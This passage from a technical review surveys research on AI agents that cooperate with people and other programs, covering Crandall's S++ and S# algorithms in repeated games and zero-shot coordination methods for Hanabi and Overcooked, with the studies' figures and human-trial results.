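An algorithm that minimises regret would therefore choose a payoff of 0.24 over one of 0.6. Regret treats the partner's moves as fixed, although tit-for-tat defected only because you did. Crandall proposed a different measure, disappointment, which compares your payoff with what your best strategy would have earned if the partner had been reacting to that strategy all along. Always cooperating has a disappointment of zero, and always defecting has a disappointment of 0.36. An agent can't calculate its disappointment while playing a stranger, because it can't replay the game to see how the stranger would have reacted. The algorithm therefore can't use disappointment to learn, though researchers can use it to judge the algorithm afterwards.

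No algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment either. Crandall describes a partner who cooperates for 100 rounds and then continues only if your first 100 moves matched a secret sequence, which you would need to know in advance. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) shows that in some infinitely repeated games, an adaptive partner can keep lengthening how long you must stick to one strategy before its own behavior settles, so you never find out what each strategy would earn in the long run. S++'s first place is therefore evidence about the 25 algorithms in the comparison, which are plausible partners but not all possible ones.

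The rankings also favor algorithms that earn high payoffs for themselves, no matter how they do it. S++ cooperates with partners like itself but exploits weaker ones. In Chicken, it taught one of the simpler learning programs to accept being bullied.

### How S++ chooses a strategy

S++ consists of a set of strategies, which Crandall calls experts, and a rule for choosing among them. It calculates the experts from the payoffs before the game begins. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. S++ first looks for possible deals by maximising a weighted sum of the two payoffs,

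*ω* × (own payoff) + (1 − *ω*) × (partner's payoff),

for several values of *ω* between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.1 on its own payoff, the best outcome is 0 for S++ and 5 for the partner. A weight of 0.5 gives 3 each, and 0.9 gives 5 and 0. S++ then adds deals that alternate between two of these outcomes. For example, alternating between "3 each" and "5 and 0" averages 4 for S++ and 1.5 for the partner. It leaves out longer cycles because a partner would struggle to recognise them.

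The version that played with people kept five deals, ranging from generous to greedy, and built two experts from each. One plays its part of the deal. The other, a trigger strategy, also punishes a partner who gains by breaking the deal, until the partner has lost more than it gained. For example, if the deal gives each player 3 points a round and the partner defects once to get 5, the trigger strategy then defects too, which limits the partner to at most 1 point a round. After two rounds of punishment, the partner has at most 7 points from three rounds, compared with 9 if it had kept the deal. The trigger strategy then goes back to playing its part of the deal.

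Three more experts brought the total to 13. One is cautious and secures the maximin value, the highest payoff S++ can guarantee itself whatever the partner does (1 point here, by defecting). Another is a simple learning program like the older one from the 2014 study.

Each expert has a potential, *ρ*, which is the average payoff it could reasonably hope to earn. For a trigger strategy, this is what S++ gets if the partner responds sensibly and accepts the deal. S++ also maintains an aspiration level, *α*, the payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. In the 2014 version, *α* starts at the highest potential of any expert. S++ considers only the experts whose potential is at least *α*, picks one of them and follows it for *m* rounds. If *R* is its average payoff over those rounds, it then updates its aspiration:

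*α* ← *λ*<sup>*m*</sup>*α* + (1 − *λ*<sup>*m*</sup>)*R*

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration changes. Suppose *α* is 3, *λ*<sup>*m*</sup> is 0.8, and the partner has been defecting, so S++ averaged 1. The new aspiration is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. If S++ averages 1 again over the next *m* rounds, the aspiration falls to 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.28. The table shows how this affects a simplified set of five experts.

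| Expert | Potential | *α* = 3 | *α* = 2.6 | *α* = 2.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 4 for S++ and 1.5 for the partner | 4 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Offers 3 each | 3 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Offers 2.5 each, by taking turns to defect | 2.5 | Excluded | Excluded | Kept |
| Offers 1.5 for S++ and 4 for the partner | 1.5 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Defects for a guaranteed 1 | 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

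After the first disappointing spell, S++ considers the same deals as before, and after the second it also considers a slightly worse one. It would consider the deal that gives it 1.5 only after seven such spells. S++ therefore tries the deals that could give it high payoffs and moves to worse ones only after those have failed. With *λ* at 0.99, the value Crandall used in 2014, even the fall from 3 to 2.6 would take about 22 rounds.

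In the 2014 version, S++ stays with its current expert if *R* is at least *α*. Otherwise it stays with probability (*R*/*α*)<sup>*m*</sup> and picks a surviving expert at random the rest of the time. With *R* = 1, *α* = 2.6 and *m* = 2, it would stay about 15 per cent of the time. Crandall also added safeguards, including one that switches to the cautious expert if S++'s total falls too far below what that expert would have guaranteed.

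Most of the improvement came from excluding experts. Crandall added this step to four existing algorithms for choosing among experts, and it greatly reduced disappointment for all four. Without it, they spent the early rounds trying poor strategies and behaved too erratically for a partner to adapt. The step can also slow an agent down. Against Bully, where the best reply is often a modest deal, one of the four did better in the first 100 rounds without it.

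### What S# adds

S++ cooperated with other programs but not reliably with people. Crandall and colleagues suspected that it needed cheap talk, which earlier research had found to help people cooperate in repeated games. Most learning programs' internal numbers don't correspond to anything a person would say, but each expert in S++ stands for an idea people already have, such as a fair deal or a punishment. The researchers' new program, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), turns those ideas into messages.

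At the start of each round, both players choose messages from a fixed list, and neither sees the other's until both have sent them. S# bases its messages on the expert it is following and on what has just happened. If that expert is a trigger strategy, S# first proposes the deal and threatens to punish a breach. It praises a partner who complies and complains about one who does not. If the partner has gained by defecting, S# announces a punishment, sends gloating messages while carrying it out, then says it forgives the partner and repeats the offer. BYU News' *Let's make a deal* quotes some of the phrases, including "Sweet. We are getting rich!", "Curse you!" and "In your face!"

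These messages depend on events such as "the partner broke the deal and profited", which can occur in any game, so nobody has to write new messages for each game. In games with several moves per round, where spelling out a whole plan would be tedious, S# instead proposes a "fair" deal or one in which "I get the higher payoff".

S# also takes its partner's proposals into account. It chooses only from experts that match the proposal and have a potential of at least *α*. If there are none, it chooses as S++ would. In the example above, with *α* at 2.6, a proposal of mutual cooperation narrows the choice to experts that offer each player 3. A proposal to take turns defecting, for 2.5 each, has no effect because no matching expert has a potential as high as *α*.

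A partner can exploit both honest messages and a willingness to consider proposals, for example by proposing cooperation every round and then defecting. S# therefore considers proposals less often from a partner who breaks their own. It also stops sending messages to a partner who repeatedly ignores its proposals, partly to reveal less about its plans and partly because people use silence as a punishment.

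### How people played with S#

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies of S# with 220 participants, who played 472 repeated games in total. In the last study, 66 volunteers played with each other and with S# in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game. The computer hid their partner's identity. Players could send messages in only some of the games. Without messages, S# was reduced to S++.

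The main measure was the proportion of rounds in which both players cooperated. "Cooperate" has an obvious meaning in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in every game, so the study defined mutual cooperation as the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values (the payoffs they can guarantee themselves). In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player can guarantee 1 point, so mutual cooperation scores (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. Taking turns to defect scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the deal that gives the players 4 and 1.5 points scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so mutual cooperation is the solution.

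The definition of mutual cooperation can be demanding. In the Block Game, which Crandall and colleagues used in another of their studies, two players take turns choosing from nine blocks until each has three. They can each earn 18 points every round, or they can alternate between rounds, with one taking the best set for 40 points and leaving the other 10, so that each averages 25. Only alternating counts as mutual cooperation, even though many people would call the first arrangement cooperative too. In the last study, though, the measure correlated closely with players' earnings (0.91), so it at least tracked something that mattered to them.

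Without messages, pairs of people did not cooperate often, and neither did people paired with the S# program. With messages, mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair. Pairs of S# programs cooperated more often than either, and even without messages they cooperated about as often as the other pairs did with messages.

Participants rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and took it for a person about as often. S# made more threats and hostile remarks than people did, while people gave more praise. Where no difference was detected, one may still exist, and the analysis of how quickly pairs began to cooperate drew on only 36 pairings of each kind that involved people. The doubling is stronger evidence, and it is supported by results from the Block Game, where an early version of S# earned substantially more with people when it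 could send messages, even though it ignored theirs.

### Loyalty and honesty

Crandall and colleagues attribute the machines' advantage over pairs of people to two behaviors. After two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, S# seldom deviated, but many people did, and almost all of those people earned less as a result. S# also usually did what it had proposed, while a sizable share of participants broke some of their promises. Crandall told BYU News that about half of the participants lied at some point.

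S#'s loyalty follows from its rule for choosing experts. Suppose both players are cooperating for 3 points each and S#'s aspiration is 2.6. Because its payoff exceeds its aspiration, S# stays with the same expert. The aspiration then rises towards 3 but never passes it, so S# keeps cooperating instead of trying for 5. Honesty is built in, because S# derives its messages from what the chosen expert is about to do. Only the loyalty is learned, although Crandall described the algorithm as learning that moral traits are good.

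To estimate how much these habits mattered, the researchers used the records of human pairs. They calculated that if everyone had been loyal and honest, both players would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S# did. The calculation leaves all other behavior unchanged, although people who trusted each other more might have played differently throughout. Some of the machines' lead may also come from a form of the self-play advantage that agents have in Hanabi, since two copies of S# share the same set of deals and the same way of describing them.

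The result for mixed pairs is more relevant to someone building a partner for people. Pairs of S# and a person did about as well as pairs of people, and did much better when the partners could talk. This is an achievement, but a narrower one than suggested by the question in the university's headline, whether AI could compromise better than humans. People keep their habits when paired with S#, which can respond to a broken promise but can't prevent one.

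### Where S# would struggle

S# needs both players' payoffs to calculate its deals, and a negotiation assistant or a merging car rarely knows the other side's. There is some evidence that the method tolerates mistakes. In 2014, Crandall ran a tournament of 50 random games with payoffs between 0 and 1, adding random errors to what each program knew about its partner's payoffs. Even when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, S++ earned only slightly less. The earnings of programs that relied on calculating one good strategy in advance fell much more, because they had fewer alternatives, while S++ could abandon a deal that wasn't earning enough. But all the players were programs, and the payoffs stayed the same from round to round.

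Punishment works well with two players because it falls on the one who broke the deal. In a larger group, an agent that defects to punish one member may also hurt everyone else, and they may retaliate. Crandall and colleagues left games with more players, hidden information or changing payoffs to future work. They had already handled games with many moves, using a method introduced in Crandall (2015), *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, that reduces such a game to a choice among a handful of strategies.

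Communication was easier than it would be outside the laboratory. Crandall and colleagues limited S# and the human players to the same 19 messages, so S# never had to interpret an unfamiliar sentence. Language models can now hold an open conversation, but their messages, unlike S#'s, need not follow from what they are about to do. The participants also did not know when their partner was a machine, and people tend to cooperate less when they know.

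S# also needs many rounds to lower its aspiration and to carry out its threats, so it would be of little use to two drivers who meet once at a junction.

### Agents that check their own assumptions

S++ detects an unsuitable expert by following it and earning too little. Pedersen and Crandall (2023), in *AlegAATr the Bandit*, tried to detect this sooner by checking the assumptions about the partner on which each strategy relies. For example, a strategy that punishes defectors relies on the partner being willing to cooperate and returning to cooperation after punishment. Their agent, AlegAATr, scores each assumption between 0 (false) and 1 (true) as the game proceeds. It converts these scores into a correction for each strategy, using what it learned in earlier simulated games about how much broken assumptions reduce that strategy's payoff. It then multiplies each strategy's expected payoff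 by its correction, so 60 points with a correction of 0.5 becomes 30, and follows the strategy with the highest result.

This makes AlegAATr quick to respond. In one simulated Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner defected for ten rounds and then became willing to cooperate. AlegAATr immediately raised its estimates for the cooperative strategies, and the two began cooperating. But it kept cooperating less reliably than S#. When it played a copy of itself, both cooperated for several rounds until AlegAATr predicted that bullying would earn a higher payoff and defected. It returned to cooperation after the copy retaliated. Defecting against a person could do more harm, because people may hold a grudge and take longer than a program to cooperate again.

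AlegAATr earned more than S++ in 20-round games among programs. Pedersen and Crandall then had 33 people play the Block Game against AlegAATr, S++ and two other algorithms, and suggested to some of them that bullying or cooperating might work well. AlegAATr's lead over S++ in the games with people was small and could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.51). S++ doesn't use messages, so the study doesn't show how AlegAATr would compare with S#, whose main advantage with people was that it could talk to them.

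Someone has to identify the assumptions and write a program to check each one. The more carefully built of AlegAATr's two versions needed 19 such checks for six strategies. *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2025) describes a method for generating the scores automatically.

### Larger groups

The group has also studied games with more than two players. *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents* (Skaggs, Richards and colleagues, 2024) considers societies whose members have conflicting interests and unequal power. One setting for this work is the Junior High Game, in which players compete for popularity. In each round, players can give tokens to others, steal from them or keep their own. Giving makes the recipient more popular but doesn't directly benefit the giver, while stealing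 helps the thief at the victim's expense. Tokens from popular players count for more. A player can cooperate with some people while competing with others, which isn't possible in a two-player game. *Toward Understanding Multi-Agent Decision Making in Complex Societies* (Skaggs, 2025) concludes that sustaining cooperation depends on being aware of communities and reasoning about how others will respond.

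*REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2026) examines why neural networks often fail to learn when to cooperate. It scores each network's adaptability with two tests. One measures how close the network comes to the best possible payoff with uncooperative partners, and the other measures how close it comes to the payoff of full cooperation with cooperative ones. The adaptability score is the lower of the two results, so a network can't score well by always defecting or always cooperating.

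In the usual training method, a network mostly chooses the strategy that currently looks best and occasionally tries another at random, so an early preference tends to reinforce itself. Pedersen and Crandall trained 90 networks this way in a Stag Hunt for three hunters on a grid. In the tests, 41 always chased the hare and 49 always chased the stag, whatever the other hunters did. In the alternative method, the network first chose entirely at random and learned from the results, then played whatever looked best and learned again. This raised the average adaptability score from 0.19 to 0.42 across the Stag Hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a ten-player Junior High Game. Adding the assumption scores to the network's inputs helped much less.

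A score of 0.42 is still well below the maximum of 1. Seven people who played the Stag Hunt scored only 0.05, lower than any of the programs, mainly because many of them chased the stag every time. But they had no training, and the grid, whose opposite edges were connected, may have confused them. The other players in the Junior High tests were all programs, and most followed simple rules such as "always steal" or tit-for-tat. These results therefore don't show whether such an agent could do well in a group of people, who can form alliances and change sides.

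## Building a partner for a shared task

When all players receive the same reward, an agent doesn't need S#'s threats and bargaining, because nobody gains by breaking a deal. But it still has to coordinate with a partner whose habits it doesn't know. Developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, so the habits an agent can handle depend heavily on the partners it trains with. Training with thousands of people would be slow and expensive, so researchers have spent several years looking for substitutes.

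### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most of this research uses two games. One is Hanabi, which has a deck of 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and five complete stacks score 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses a life. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gives a team that loses all three lives a score of 0.

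Hints are scarce, so good teams have conventions that let a hint convey extra information. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a miniature version of the game in which two players get one card each. The first player must choose a different action for each possible card so that the second can tell which card it is.

Overcooked is a video game about cooks sharing a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version in which two cooks move around a grid and make onion soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns 20 points. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still or uses whatever is in front of them. Both cooks can see everything, so the difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

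Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, each with a different problem. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. The cooks in Coordination Ring share a narrow loop, so they need to go round it in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit rewards the less obvious plan of passing onions across the central counter instead of carrying them round it.

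### What happened with people in 2019

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a program on each half to imitate the players, a technique called behavior cloning. Such programs, called human proxies, stand in for people in training or tests. The researchers used one proxy as a practice partner and kept the other for testing.

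The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. With the test proxy, they struggled to match the imitation program, which only copied ordinary players. A slow partner lowers the best score any agent can reach, so Carroll and colleagues estimated that limit by training another agent with the test proxy itself. The self-play agents fell far short of that estimate, while the agent that had practised with the other proxy came closer.

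A similar gap appears between self-play agents that trained separately. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), such agents averaged 287 points in Coordination Ring when paired with copies of themselves and 41 when paired with each other.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the proxy-trained agent beat both the self-play agent and an agent trained in a small population. In the other two, it roughly matched the better of those agents. Its advantage was smaller than in the tests with a proxy. The advantage also depended partly on the exclusion of 41 games, in most of which the person did nothing or deliberately got in the agent's way. With those games included, the proxy-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance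 (*p* = 0.06).

The self-play agents often failed in simple ways. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it kept trying to travel in one direction and bumped into the person until the person gave way. The proxy-trained agent used both pots and usually followed the person's route when carrying onions. People also learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which may explain why those agents did better with people than the proxy tests suggested.

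### Better imitations of people

Training with a proxy gives the agent some experience of human habits, but someone has to record games in every new kitchen. The proxy can also be poor. Carroll and colleagues' proxies sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place. The proxies were especially weak in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the agents trained with them had no clear advantage when playing with people. The proxies also couldn't learn during a game, as people do.

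A single proxy also misses much of the variety among people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared proxies with people by each player's share of the soups delivered and of the onions put in the pot, and found that the proxies' games did not cover the range of human games. This is a problem for testing as well as training, because an agent may do well with the proxy but fail with the kinds of player the proxy leaves out.

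Newer proxies are designed to reproduce this variety. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) note that two people in the same situation may act differently because they have different intentions. Their program periodically generates a compact representation of an intention from recent play, then chooses actions that fit it. A developer can also supply the intention as text, for example to create a more cautious cook. In Overcooked, these programs scored higher with human proxies than other imitation programs did. The result is encouraging, but the test used simulated partners rather than people.

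### Removing arbitrary conventions

Other-play randomly relabels interchangeable options during training and needs no recordings of human play. In Hanabi, those options are the five colours, which can be relabelled in 120 ways.

Suppose an agent starts using a blue hint to mean "play your leftmost card", an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023). Because colours are randomly relabelled, its partner sees the hint as blue only one time in five, so the convention usually fails. The hint still shows which cards share a colour, however they are relabelled. Training therefore favors conventions that don't depend on a particular colour, which is why Hu and colleagues saw such a large improvement in play between separately trained agents.

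The method requires a list of the game's symmetries, which is computationally hard to find in general. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for this list in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* by training a series of agents. The first agent acts at random, and each later agent learns the best response to the one before it. By training all the agents at the same time, they got competitive results in Hanabi, including when the partner was a program that plays somewhat like a person.

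Relabelling also removes only choices that are exactly equivalent. If going clockwise round a kitchen takes one fewer step than going anticlockwise, the two routes are not symmetric, but cooks who choose differently will still collide. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) loosens this requirement by learning transformations that preserve the average score rather than every rule of the game. Agents trained with 11 such transformations in Hanabi averaged 23.59 points when the program applied the same transformations to their partners. This shows that the training worked, but partners with other conventions would be a harder test.

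### Practising with beginners

An other-play agent still practises with a partner as skilled as itself, whereas a person may dawdle, make mistakes or not yet know the game. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) addressed differences in both convention and skill with a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and after training. A new agent then practised with all 96 copies. The copies no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

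Including the weaker versions made a large difference. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game across the five kitchens.

| Test partner | All three versions | Fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a jointly trained population or a proxy-trained agent. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one. People often stood still, but a skilled agent in self-play almost never encounters a partner that does.

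These results show that an agent can learn to work with people without studying them, but they are weaker evidence that human recordings are unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues trained their proxies on half of five recorded games per kitchen, far fewer than Carroll and colleagues collected, so better proxies might have narrowed the gap.

Fictitious co-play also relies on chance for its variety. Many of the 32 agents could learn the same convention, and Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population.

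### Forcing partners to differ

One response is maximum-entropy population training (MEP), which gives practice partners a bonus for actions that are rare in the population. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) uses a version in which the bonus is −log *q*, where *q* is the average probability that the population gives to the action. An action with a probability of 10 per cent earns a bonus of 2.3, and one at 90 per cent earns about 0.1.

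Two partners can move differently and still follow the same convention, for example if one of them takes pointless detours. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) therefore compares conventions by how well the partners score together, and treats them as compatible if the score is high. Its method, CoMeDi, trains each new partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the existing partners.

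This gives a new partner an incentive to sabotage the game. It could detect that it is playing with an unfamiliar partner and stop working, which would lower their joint score without developing a new convention. CoMeDi discourages this by starting some practice games from situations that mismatched pairs have produced. The new partner must then score well with a copy of itself, so it can't safely treat an unfamiliar situation as a signal to stop working.

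In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, CoMeDi was the only agent to score above 3.25, the average with an expert human partner (*p* = 0.045). The result comes from one kitchen and only just reaches the usual threshold for significance. The ordinary self-play convention suited people's behavior in only half of the situations where the learned conventions called for different actions, so the agent benefited from knowing other conventions.

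*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) presents GAMMA, another method for varying the practice partners. GAMMA trains a generative model on simulated partners, human play or both, then samples new partners from the model. A small amount of human data can therefore influence a large population of partners.

### Varying the kitchen

By late 2026, more than 700 papers had used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Almost all varied only the partner, and most earlier work used the same five kitchens. An agent might therefore learn to share one particular kitchen without learning to cooperate more generally.

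Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this with a program that generates new kitchens, running agents in 100 that none of them had seen. Fictitious co-play scored 0 in every kitchen, as did E3T, a strong method that makes the practice partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. Both kinds of agent had learned in a single kitchen. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorised movements such as going to the third square from the left, which are useless once the pot is somewhere else.

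Given the zeros, the methods that won in one kitchen can't be described as generally cooperative. Comparisons within that kitchen are still fair, because every method had the same chance to learn it. In tests with people, agents trained in a single kitchen also failed in one they hadn't practised in, and people rated them the most frustrating partners.

As a remedy, Jha and colleagues returned to self-play but changed the kitchen for each practice game. To compare this with the earlier methods, let S(*π*, *π*′; *k*) be the average score when agent *π* plays with partner *π*′ in kitchen *k*. The symbol E means an average over whatever appears below it.

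| Method | What training maximises | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | S(*π*, *π*; *k*) | Nothing |
| Population training | E<sub>*π*′</sub> S(*π*, *π*′; *k*) | The partner |
| Cross-environment training | E<sub>*k*</sub> S(*π*, *π*; *k*) | The kitchen |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | E<sub>*k*, *π*′</sub> S(*π*, *π*′; *k*) | Both |

Jha and colleagues use a small game to show why changing the kitchen during training can help an agent work with a new partner. Two players start on opposite sides of a board and must reach different goals. On a fixed board, a self-play pair can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when either player is matched with a partner who learned the reverse. If the positions change every game, that rule stops working, and the players need one that takes account of where everyone is. Agents trained on changing boards scored 0.931 with new partners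 on a board they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for a player who adapts perfectly.

Adding a second pair of acceptable goals made the game harder, and the score with strangers fell to 0.404. Population training scored 0.251 and self-play 0.083, even though both had practised on the test board. Changing the surroundings therefore weakens arbitrary conventions but does not always eliminate them.

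Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people to play Overcooked in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agents had never trained in either kitchen, unlike their main rivals, but still scored higher with people than fictitious co-play did. They scored lower than E3T, but people rated them as better partners than E3T, and they collided with people less often. Jha and colleagues think the agents lost some points by getting out of people's way and by adapting to their inefficient plans.

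Carroll and colleagues anticipated part of this result in 2019, when they wrote that training one agent on arbitrary kitchens might make self-play more viable by forcing the agent to learn more general ways of coordinating.

The 100 test kitchens were not entirely new, however. The generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens, but it builds them all from the walls of the original five, and the cooks always make the same soup. An agent that copes with a rearranged kitchen may still fail with a new recipe. Further training in one kitchen improved results there but worsened them in unfamiliar kitchens.

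### Varying both

Combining new kitchens with varied partners failed at first. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partners to cross-environment training, the average score between separately trained agents in the five original kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. They attributed the drop to noisier training, which probably needed larger networks and more time.

Zhang and colleagues found a combination that works, called Cross-Environment Co-Play. They trained partners by self-play across random kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each, as in fictitious co-play. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with them, again in random kitchens.

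They also gave the new agent the extra task of predicting what the kitchen would look like one step later. If the partner is holding an onion next to a pot, a correct prediction depends on whether the partner will drop it in, so the agent has to learn about its partner as well as the kitchen. Training maximises the average score minus *λ* times the prediction error, where *λ* sets how much prediction counts. Removing the prediction task clearly reduced the agent's scores when it played with separately trained agents.

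The agents learned to distinguish partners by skill. In one situation, the top pot holds two onions and the nearer pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent puts its onion in the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to help fill the pots. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the top pot and add the last onion itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking. The agents' estimates of people's skill loosely matched how much experience those people reported having with the game.

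Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored higher than the other five across the two kitchens, although it had trained in neither. Four of the others (fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE) had trained in the test kitchen, and the fifth was Jha and colleagues' cross-environment agent. People also found the new agent more adaptable and less frustrating. Zhang and colleagues did not test E3T, which had outscored the cross-environment agent with people in the earlier study, so their claim to the best results with people is not fully established.

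The improvement probably came more from practising in many kitchens than from the variety of partners within any one of them. The new method's partners were less varied than those of the other methods, scoring 0.299 on a measure that is 0 when all the partners act alike, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play and 0.429 for CoMeDi. But varied partners still helped in a simpler game in which two players must meet at the same goal. With new partners in new places, cross-environment training alone scored about half as much as training that also used varied partners.

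### Blocking and steering

Kang and colleagues' method, state blocking, creates varied partners without building new kitchens. It penalises a practice partner for approaching a chosen state of the game, such as one in which the partner stands on the shortest route to the pot. The partner then has to find another way to do its job. If *r* is the usual reward and *d* is the distance from the blocked state, the partner receives

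*r* − *α*/(*d* + *ε*),

where *α* sets the size of the penalty and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. The agent in training never sees which state is blocked. It earns the normal reward and practises partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself.

Blocking some states teaches the agent little, because a partner that can't pick up onions or plates is useless. The program therefore estimates how much each block would reduce the score and chooses the most damaging ones less often over time. In Counter Circuit, agents trained this way averaged 168 points with separately trained partners, compared with 119 when the program chose blocks at random and 38 when it used no blocked partners.

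Kang and colleagues compared seven methods. In each cell below, the first number is an agent's average score with a copy of itself, and the second is its score with agents trained separately by the same method.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158, 32 | 287, 41 | 253, 187 | 200, 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103, 107 | 159, 166 | 224, 227 | 128, 140 |
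| MEP | 87, 83 | 142, 143 | 203, 205 | 38, 43 |
| GAMMA | 66, 74 | 143, 142 | 181, 182 | 108, 129 |
| E3T | 121, 38 | 181, 98 | 234, 165 | 176, 105 |
| Cross-environment training | 82, 52 | 203, 175 | 221, 219 | 112, 81 |
| State blocking | 246, 168 | 333, 316 | 257, 256 | 193, 160 |

An agent can have a small gap between the two numbers and still be a poor partner. In Forced Coordination, MEP scores no lower with strangers, but it gets only about 40 points with any partner. State blocking has the best score with strangers in all four kitchens. In a study with 40 participants, it also did best with people in all five kitchens. Participants collided with it least and gave it the highest ratings for smooth coordination.

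The ranking of the older methods is less certain. Fictitious co-play beats cross-environment training in three of these four kitchens, but Jha and colleagues found cross-environment training ahead on average across the original five. Kang and colleagues trained fictitious co-play for 30 million steps, while Jha and colleagues trained it for 3 billion. Kang and colleagues also tuned state blocking separately for each environment. State blocking trains in the kitchen where it will be used, so its scores don't show that it would work in another.

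Sheng and Paleja argue that tolerating many kinds of partner can make an agent too passive. Their method, influence-based team steering, also trains the agent to move a team towards better ways of working. They first train a pool of teams, with a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A second program learns to recognise which of these teams the current play resembles. The agent then earns a bonus whenever play comes to resemble that of the more successful teams.

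Suppose the pool contains one team with a quality score of 0.9 and another with 0.3. If current play resembles both equally, the estimated quality of that play is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If a few steps later the program gives the better team a probability of 80 per cent, the estimate rises to 0.78, and the agent receives a bonus proportional to the 0.18 increase. The agent receives no penalty if the estimate falls.

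Sheng and Paleja tested the method with 30 people. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two people and one agent. In a kitchen called Pipeline, where players must move onions a long way to earn points, a person and the steering agent averaged 251.4 points, compared with 217.0 with MEP and 173.7 with GAMMA. In the three-player version of Forced Coordination, teams averaged 479.1 points with the steering agent, 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA. Sheng and Paleja report significant advantages in these two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. The steering agent may help most when a task needs several coordinated steps before players earn any points.

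Larger teams remain difficult. In the three-player version of Pipeline, no trained agent matched a simple hand-written strategy, and people still trusted their machine teammates less than their human ones.

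## How people treat a partner they know is a machine

In the Overcooked experiments, people had nothing to gain by letting their machine partner down. In mixed-motive games they often do have something to gain, and they may cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with a person who plays in exactly the same way. This drop in cooperation is called the machine penalty. Besides training the machine, a designer therefore has to decide whether to tell people that it is a machine and whether to let it talk.

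Google's voice assistant Duplex books restaurant tables by phone. Its "ums" and pauses led people to think a person was calling, and many critics called this deceitful. Crandall and colleagues did not test how people treat a partner they know is a machine, because the people who played with S# did not know what kind of partner they had.

### The cost of an honest label

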